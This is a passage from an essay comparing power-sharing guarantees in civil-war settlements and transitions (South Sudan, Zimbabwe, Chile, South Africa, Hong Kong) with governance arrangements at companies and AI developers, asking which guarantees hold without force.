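South Sudan became independent in 2011, with Salva Kiir as president and Riek Machar as vice-president. Kiir dismissed Machar in July 2013, and that December their supporters in the army began fighting each other. Under a peace agreement of August 2015, Machar became first vice-president and his movement received 10 of the 30 ministries. Both sides were to keep their own forces at first and unify them later.

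Kiir signed the agreement with written reservations. Within weeks he replaced the country's ten states with 28, although the agreement had divided state government posts on the basis of the original ten. Machar could object but had no way to stop him.

Machar returned to the capital, Juba, in April 2016 with more than a thousand of his own soldiers for protection. When fighting broke out in July, they could not defeat Kiir's army, which used tanks and helicopters, and Machar escaped on foot towards Congo. Kiir then gave the first vice-presidency to Taban Deng Gai, who had broken with Machar but came from the same movement. The movement formally kept its seat, much as Ben & Jerry's still had a board after Magnum replaced most of the board's members.

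A second agreement in September 2018 gave Machar his old title back, now as one of five vice-presidents. It also called for a unified force of 83,000 troops before the new government took office. Machar was sworn in in February 2020, before any such force existed. The first unified troops finished training only in August 2022, and few had been deployed by 2025. The government blamed a United Nations arms embargo for part of the delay, but the two leaders also had little reason to hurry. Machar would have given up the forces that gave him bargaining power, and Kiir already commanded the regular army.

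The parties had allotted the defence ministry to Machar's movement, and his wife, Angelina Teny, was the minister. In March 2023 Kiir dismissed her and took the ministry for his own party. Holding the ministry might have been the kind of military power sharing that Johnson found effective, but it could not work that way while Kiir could remove the minister by decree.

In March 2025, a militia from Machar's ethnic group, the Nuer, overran an army base in the town of Nasir. The government accused Machar's movement of organising the attack, which the movement denied. Security forces put Machar under house arrest on 26 March. In September, prosecutors charged him with murder, treason and crimes against humanity, and Kiir suspended him from office. His trial opened in Juba on 22 September, and his lawyers argued that the court had no authority to try him.

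If Machar did help organise the attack, a government could reasonably prosecute him, since a guaranteed post should not protect anyone from a murder charge. But his rival controlled the security forces that detained him and was able to suspend him before any verdict. Machar had twice negotiated a post just below the president, but neither deal gave him control over anything that could have kept him in it.

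### Zimbabwe's unity government

Zimbabwe's opposition had no army to give up. In March 2008 Morgan Tsvangirai, leader of the Movement for Democratic Change, won more votes than President Robert Mugabe in the first round of the presidential election but, by the official count, not a majority. He withdrew from the second round because of violence against his supporters. South Africa's Thabo Mbeki mediated an agreement that September, and a unity government took office in February 2009.

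Tsvangirai became prime minister, and his colleague Tendai Biti became finance minister. The agreement gave Mugabe's party, ZANU-PF, 15 ministries and the two opposition factions 16 between them. Mugabe remained president and commander of the armed forces. His party kept the ministries of defence, state security and justice, while the two sides shared home affairs, which was responsible for the police.

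The finance ministry gave the opposition some real authority. Shortly before the coalition took office, the previous government had let people use foreign currencies, which ended hyperinflation. Biti kept that policy and limited spending to what the treasury collected. Schools and hospitals reopened, and the economy began to grow again. This post was much better for the opposition than a seat on an advisory council would have been.

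But Biti could manage only the money that reached the treasury. He repeatedly complained that it received far less than it should have from the Marange diamond fields, where companies linked to the state and military mined. He did not control the mines or the soldiers guarding them, so he could not make the companies pay.

Mugabe also refused to give up important appointments. He had reappointed the central bank governor and named an attorney general without the opposition's agreement, and he kept both in office. He would not swear in Roy Bennett, Tsvangirai's choice for deputy agriculture minister. Tsvangirai appealed to the southern African governments that had backed the agreement. They urged the parties to carry it out, but did not force Mugabe to comply.

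Senior officers said publicly that they would not accept Tsvangirai as president. The coalition produced a new constitution, which voters approved in March 2013, but it left the same people in charge of the army and police. In July Mugabe won the presidential election with 61% of the vote to Tsvangirai's 34%. Tsvangirai called the election fraudulent, but the coalition had ended, and so had the office of prime minister. Because the guaranteed posts had expired, Mugabe regained full control without having to remove anyone from them.

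Four years after Zimbabwe's power-sharing government ended, the army forced President Mugabe to resign. The security posts his party had kept from the opposition turned out to matter more than the presidency.

### How far to trust the comparisons

Countries usually adopt power sharing when violence is severe, so a simple comparison can make it look as if power sharing causes violence. Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *Building Bridges to Peace*, tried to correct for this. They combined monthly records of violence in more than 170 countries with about 440 power-sharing agreements, and adjusted for the violence expected in each country given its recent history.

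With this correction, power sharing reduced the occurrence of violence by 8% and its intensity by 18%. For the 73 comprehensive agreements, which tried to settle the main issues of a conflict together, the reductions were 10% and 30%. These effects are useful but modest, and almost 90% of the agreements did not end political violence completely. Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* looked specifically at groups governing together in the central executive and concluded that this works much better than its reputation suggests.

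The correction may not be perfect. Negotiators sometimes know a war is winding down before deaths decline, and an agreement signed then would get credit for a peace that was coming anyway. Johnson looked for conditions that predicted which settlements would share power and found no clear pattern. This is somewhat reassuring, although she could only test conditions she could measure.

The small number of cases is harder to fix. Hoddie and Hartzell studied 16 agreements, and a different outcome in two or three of them could have changed their result. Mueller and Rauh use far more observations, but many of their agreements are successive attempts to end the same war.

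Most of these studies also measure whether peace lasted, which is different from whether the weaker side influenced the government. In Sierra Leone, the Lomé agreement brought the rebels of the Revolutionary United Front into the cabinet as a minority. According to *The Implementation of the Lomé Agreement in Sierra Leone*, this marginalised them further. With their leaders settled in the capital and the movement split, the government could easily arrest the rebel leader Foday Sankoh and remove the threat. The cabinet seats were a step towards the rebels losing all their power, which many people in Sierra Leone had good reason to welcome, given how the rebels had treated civilians.

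Letting former enemies keep armed forces avoids that outcome, at the risk of another war. Machar's soldiers protected him in Juba in 2016, but their presence also allowed a confrontation between guards to become a battle. Critics add that rewarding armed groups with office encourages others to take up arms. Constraining rules avoid both problems because they give no group troops or posts. However, they need judges and officers who will enforce them against the president, and countries leaving a civil war often have few such people.

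### What has no counterpart in a company

Civil wars are hard to settle because rebels fear being killed if they disarm and the government then breaks its promises, so they may reject even an agreement that is 95% safe. This fear is mostly absent from companies. A safety director who joins a developer's board does not risk death if the chief executive breaks a promise, so a director or trustee can reasonably accept much worse odds.

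Companies also operate under courts that can enforce their agreements, whereas Walter's argument assumes that no legitimate government exists to do so. A court can enforce a merger contract in New York or a memorandum with California's attorney general. Unilever was expected to obey the judge when the directors of Ben & Jerry's sued it.

Regional self-government has no close equivalent at AI developers either. A developer could put a safety team in a separate subsidiary with its own computers, but the parent company would still pay for both, whereas a province has its own taxpayers and a population that may be willing to defend it.

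Johnson's finding about temporary coalitions also depends partly on elections, which happen on a known date and can leave a former rebel group with nothing. Companies rarely have a set date when control could change, though a sale or a stock market listing can change who appoints the directors.

The nearest thing to an army inside an AI developer is probably its skilled staff, who can stop much of the work by leaving. Rebel commanders can order their troops to fight, but OpenAI's directors had no such authority over the employees who threatened to resign in November 2023. People who lose a dispute at a company can also join a competitor or start a new business, whereas the losers of a civil war usually have to go on living under the winners.

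## Guarantees left behind by departing rulers: Chile, South Africa and Hong Kong

A ruler who agrees to leave office can write his own guarantees while he still commands the state, whereas rebels who end a civil war have to win theirs from a government. The ruler has good reason to write them, because his successors could put him on trial or seize his allies' property. Chile's generals, South Africa's white minority government and the British in Hong Kong all left such guarantees, and some lasted much longer than others.

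Departing dictators often leave a constitution in place. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, count 122 transitions from dictatorship to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them, the new democracy began under a constitution the dictatorship had adopted.

These constitutions seem to protect the rulers who wrote them. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) tracks the fate of the last dictator before each of 113 transitions, within a year of leaving office. Where the dictatorship's constitution stayed in force, 5 of 54 (9%) were killed or ended up in prison or exile, compared with 14 of 59 (24%) elsewhere. The gap remained after controlling for national income, civil war and how the dictator had come to power.

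But a dictator strong enough to impose a constitution might have escaped prison without one. To account for this, Albertus and Menaldo used the capacity of the state and the strength of its legislature to predict which dictators would leave a constitution behind, then checked whether those dictators fared better. This method works only if a capable state does not protect a former dictator in other ways, which is doubtful because such a state often has a capable army. The one-year limit also excludes later events, so Augusto Pinochet of Chile counts as unpunished even though British police arrested him eight years after he left the presidency.

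### Chile: five protections and when they ended

Pinochet took power in a coup in 1973. In 1980, his government won approval for a new constitution in a vote held under a state of emergency, with no organised opposition. The constitution provided for another vote in 1988 on whether he should stay in office, and 55% voted against him. Before he handed over the presidency in March 1990, his government adjusted the rules. For example, it cut the first presidential term from eight years to four because it expected the opposition to win the next election.

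| Protection | What held it in place | Lasted after March 1990 | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinochet's command of the army | The constitution, and his authority over the troops | 8 years | He retired on schedule in March 1998 |
| Commanders' protection from dismissal | A security council on which the armed forces and police had four seats | 15 years | Congress restored the president's power in 2005 |
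| Appointed and lifetime senators | The large majority needed to change the constitution | 16 years | Congress abolished them in 2005, and the last left in March 2006 |
| Electoral system | The votes of the right-wing parties it favoured | 25 years | Congress replaced it in 2015 |
| Military share of copper revenue | A law that made the payments automatic | 29 years | Congress repealed it in 2019 and phased out the payments |

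The security council named four of the nine appointed senators, the Supreme Court three and the president two. The nine sat alongside 38 elected senators and made up about 19% of the chamber, enough to help the right-wing parties block constitutional changes, which needed the votes of 60% or two-thirds of both chambers.

Under the electoral system, each district elected two members, and a coalition won both seats only if it received at least twice as many votes as its nearest rival. With two coalitions, 34% of the vote was therefore enough to win half the seats. The designers had seen the results of the 1988 vote and expected the Right to win between a third and a half of the vote in most districts.

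Pinochet's command of the army gave him more immediate protection. In December 1990, while Congress was investigating payments from the army to his son, he confined troops to barracks across the country. When the case resumed in May 1993, soldiers in combat dress gathered near the presidential palace. Two years later, President Eduardo Frei asked the state's lawyers to drop the case.

Pinochet's next post, as a senator for life from March 1998, protected him less. Its immunity applied only in Chile, and he was in London that October when Spain asked for his extradition. Britain sent him home in 2000 on grounds of ill health. Chilean courts then removed his immunity, and he died in 2006 with charges against him but no conviction.

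Chile abolished its appointed Senate seats partly because the centre-left had begun to fill them. The centre-left won the first three presidential elections, so its presidents gained the right to appoint senators and to sit in the Senate for life after leaving office. By 2005, the Right could expect these seats to favour its opponents. According to Albertus and Menaldo, the Right agreed to abolish them in return for a stronger legislature and a constitutional court that could help defend the electoral system.

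The military's copper funding lasted longest, although it began before Pinochet. A 1958 law already required the state mining company, Codelco, to help pay for the military, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies military spending. Pinochet's government strengthened the law, which came to require Codelco to hand over 10% of its export sales. Congress had no say over how the military spent the money. Sebastián Piñera, a conservative president, led the repeal and called the arrangement "absurd", according to Sherwood (2019). Even after the repeal, Codelco's payments were to decline over more than a decade. LatinNews' *In brief* (2019) reported that the armed forces also got a replacement fund and a financing plan covering at least eight years.

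In Chile, the copper law's guaranteed funding therefore outlasted the appointed senators' seats, but the record is not evidence that guarantees need force or money to last. The electoral system had neither behind it and survived nine years longer than the appointed senators. Like the copper law, it worked automatically, so a new president could not use appointments to turn it against the people it was meant to protect.

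### South Africa: posts, jobs and a court

South Africa's white minority government, led by the National Party, negotiated its departure with the African National Congress (ANC). The interim constitution they agreed on in 1993 guaranteed a government of national unity until 1999. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a proportionate share of cabinet posts, and any party with at least 80 could name a deputy president. The National Party won 82 seats in April 1994. Its leader, F. W. de Klerk, became a deputy president under Nelson Mandela, and the party received six ministries.

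The constitution called for cabinet ministers to consider "the consensus-seeking spirit" of the arrangement together with the need for effective government. It did not require them to decide by consensus, although Albertus and Menaldo say they had to. ANC ministers were a large majority and could go ahead without the National Party's agreement.

The ANC respected the guarantee, but the National Party gave it up. On 8 May 1996, the elected assembly approved a permanent constitution with no such guarantee after 1999. The next day, de Klerk announced that his party would leave the government. The party won less than 7% of the vote in 1999 and later dissolved. Its posts had given it a public role but little power to change what the government did.

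The Inkatha Freedom Party, a mainly Zulu party that had fought the ANC for years, stayed in the cabinet until 2004. It had no right to its posts after 1999, but the ANC kept offering them, largely because both parties wanted to avoid a return to violence in KwaZulu-Natal.

Another clause protected soldiers, police and civil servants from replacement. Joe Slovo, a leader of the South African Communist Party, had proposed such guarantees in 1992, partly because officials who feared for their jobs could disrupt the transition. These officials already ran the ministries and the army, so the new government would have faced serious trouble if it had broken its promise. Georg Meiring, who had commanded the armed forces under de Klerk, kept that job until 1998.

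The interim constitution also set out 34 principles that the permanent one had to follow, and required a new Constitutional Court to certify that it did. In September 1996 the court refused to certify the text, partly because it gave the provinces substantially less power than they already had. The assembly amended the text, and the court approved it in December. The ANC, which held about 64% of the assembly's seats, complied even though the judges had no troops to enforce their ruling.

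Albertus and Menaldo suggest that governments accept rulings like this partly because ignoring the rules they dislike would weaken respect for the rules they rely on. The ANC had also spent decades under courts that could not protect its members from the state, and many of its leaders wanted a strong court.

The permanent constitution's property clause requires "just and equitable" compensation when the state takes property, but defines the public interest to include land reform. In December 2021 the ANC tried to amend the clause to allow expropriation without compensation. The amendment got 204 of the 267 votes it needed. The ANC and the more radical Economic Freedom Fighters together had enough seats to pass it, but disagreed about how far it should go. A law that President Cyril Ramaphosa signed in January 2025 permits zero compensation in some cases, so the government may yet achieve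 part of its aim without amending the clause.

Albertus and Menaldo present South Africa as a democracy that its old rulers designed for themselves. They point out that Black South Africans earned on average a sixth of what white South Africans did, and that the old elite still owned much of the economy. Yet much of that inequality would probably have persisted under any constitution that did not confiscate property, because white South Africans already owned most of the farms and companies. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, also doubts that their idea of an "elite-biased democracy" fits the country precisely. Their statistics don't test their claim about South Africa, because it is not among their 122 transitions. It is presumably missing because a country counts as a democracy in their data only if power changes hands between parties.

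### Hong Kong: a promise without an enforcer

In Hong Kong, the departing ruler was a foreign state, and the new ruler was much stronger. Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration in 1984, and Britain handed over the territory on 1 July 1997. China declared that Hong Kong would keep its capitalist economy, its freedoms of speech, press and assembly, and its own executive, legislature and courts. Beijing would control defence and foreign affairs. These policies were to "remain unchanged for 50 years", until 2047.

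The Declaration named no court or arbitrator to settle disputes. A joint group of diplomats could discuss them, but it stopped work in 2000. British troops left at the handover and Chinese troops moved in. China put the promises into the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution, but gave the standing committee of its own parliament the final power to interpret that law. As at Ben & Jerry's, the party that might want to break the promises controlled the body best placed to enforce them.

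At first, the guarantees to Hong Kong held largely because keeping them served both Hong Kong and mainland China. Hong Kong's economy was about 18% the size of the mainland's in 1997, and foreign companies used it as their way into the Chinese market. Local political pressure could also protect the guarantees. In 2003, half a million people marched against a national security bill, a party allied to the government withdrew its support, and the government dropped the bill without any outside power having to step in.

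By 2020 Hong Kong's economy was less than 3% the size of the mainland's, so Beijing had less to lose. It also believed it had more to gain after huge and sometimes violent protests in 2019 and elections that year in which pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the territory's 18 district councils. On 30 June 2020, Beijing imposed a national security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with up to life in prison. It also set up a mainland security office outside the jurisdiction of the local courts.

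In February 2021, Hong Kong's highest court ruled that it could not review whether the security law was constitutional. Its judges could not do what South Africa's had done in 1996, because the Basic Law had never given them final authority over Beijing. In March, Beijing enlarged the city's legislature from 70 seats to 90 and cut the number that voters elect directly from 35 to 20, and a committee now vets every candidate.

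China denies that it broke a promise. It says the fifty-year policy was its own, the Declaration gave Britain no right to supervise Hong Kong after 1997, and national security is always a matter for the central government. A foreign ministry spokesman said in 2017 that the Declaration was a historical document with no practical significance. China also argues that the law restored order and that "one country, two systems" continues. Hong Kong still has its own currency, low taxes and common-law courts.

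Britain regards the Declaration as a binding treaty and said in March 2021 that China was in "a state of ongoing non-compliance" with it. Britain has the better argument about the security law, since under the Basic Law Hong Kong shall make laws against treason, secession and subversion "on its own". Beijing's case is easier to defend on the 2021 changes, because the Declaration requires the legislature to be constituted by elections but doesn't specify how many members voters must choose directly. No body that both governments accept can rule on either question.

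Hong Kong's political guarantees lasted 23 of the promised 50 years. Britain could not restore them, but it opened a route to citizenship for holders of British National (Overseas) status and their families. More than 100,000 people have moved to Britain. The offer has protected the people who left much better than it has protected the city's institutions.

### When a post also shifts power

*Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023), a review of research on dictatorships, explains why some posts give their holders so little power. Under its definition, a deal shares power only if it gives the other side benefits and makes it damaging for the ruler to take them back. Government jobs for Saudi citizens meet the first condition but not the second.

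Control of the armed forces is different because a defence minister who deals directly with senior officers can credibly threaten a coup if the ruler tries to remove him. This matches the evidence from civil wars that military command posts help peace last, though the defence ministry did not protect Machar's movement in South Sudan. But the minister can also use the same officers to take over from the ruler.

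Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger. Roessler expects rivals inside an African government to use their positions to stage coups, because they do not trust the ruler to keep his promises. Meng expects sharing power to make a regime more stable, because it stops the ruler from gaining so much power that he can ignore everyone else. Her data cover 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010. Paine suggests that both can be right, since deals failed more often in countries that had contained large states before colonisation, where groups had a history of war and slave raiding.

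Former comrades may find such promises easier to believe. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine argue that rebel leaders have to delegate to their commanders during a long war and that the trust this builds makes later deals credible.

A ruling party can also constrain a leader, but usually only if it existed before the regime took power. Meng found that many parties did not outlive the founding leader. Succession rules can reduce the risk of a fight when a ruler leaves. In Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, each president served a single six-year term and chose his successor, which ended violent contests for the post. Elsewhere, naming an heir early can be risky, because officials may shift their loyalty to the heir before the ruler is ready to leave.

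Meng and colleagues also describe a model by Fearon and Francois of constitutions biased towards an old elite. In the model, the new majority respects the constitution as long as the elite could still stage a coup. As the elite loses influence in the army, the threat weakens and the majority can rewrite the rules.

The evidence on when constitutions change is broadly consistent with this. Albertus and Menaldo followed the 80 democracies that had inherited a dictatorship's constitution. Fifty amended or replaced it, eight returned to dictatorship before changing it, and the other 22 had left it unchanged by 2006. The estimated rate of change was 156% higher once the former dictator had died, though the margin of error is wide, from about 20% to more than 400%. The deaths of caretaker leaders, who had held power briefly to organise elections, made no detectable difference. Recessions made change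 more likely only after the former dictator had died.

Chile does not fit the theory neatly, because its main reforms came a year before Pinochet died. Albertus and Menaldo reply that the prosecutions had already weakened him. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a living dictator can count as either strong or weak. The 156% figure also includes minor amendments, and the results are somewhat weaker for major ones alone.

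### Guarantees that held without force

Money and the ability to leave can protect a guarantee when its holders have no soldiers. After England's revolution of 1688, Parliament approved budgets for only a year at a time, so the king could not govern for long without Parliament. In medieval Europe, many monarchs gave merchants charters and seats in parliament because merchants could hide their wealth from tax collectors. Meng and colleagues cite a study by Wang, which found that the rule of law in modern China is stronger in regions dominated by foreign investors, who can withdraw their capital. That ability may also help explain why Hong Kong's commercial law has fared better than its elections.

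Other guarantees last because the winners come to like them. Sweden's conservatives secured proportional representation before they accepted votes for all men, so that their parties would keep some seats. Sweden still uses it more than a century later because it gives other parties a fair share as well. Chile still has Pinochet's much-amended constitution because voters have not agreed on anything better. They rejected a left-wing draft in 2022 and a right-wing one in 2023.

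Guarantees backed by force do not always last either. Turkey's generals wrote protections for themselves into the constitution of the early 1980s, and the Justice and Development Party removed several of them after winning elections.

It is often hard to tell whether a guarantee holds because people respect it or because they fear force, since nobody has to carry out a threat that works. South Africa's property clause is an unusually clear case because, by the 2021 vote, the National Party no longer existed and its generals had long since retired.
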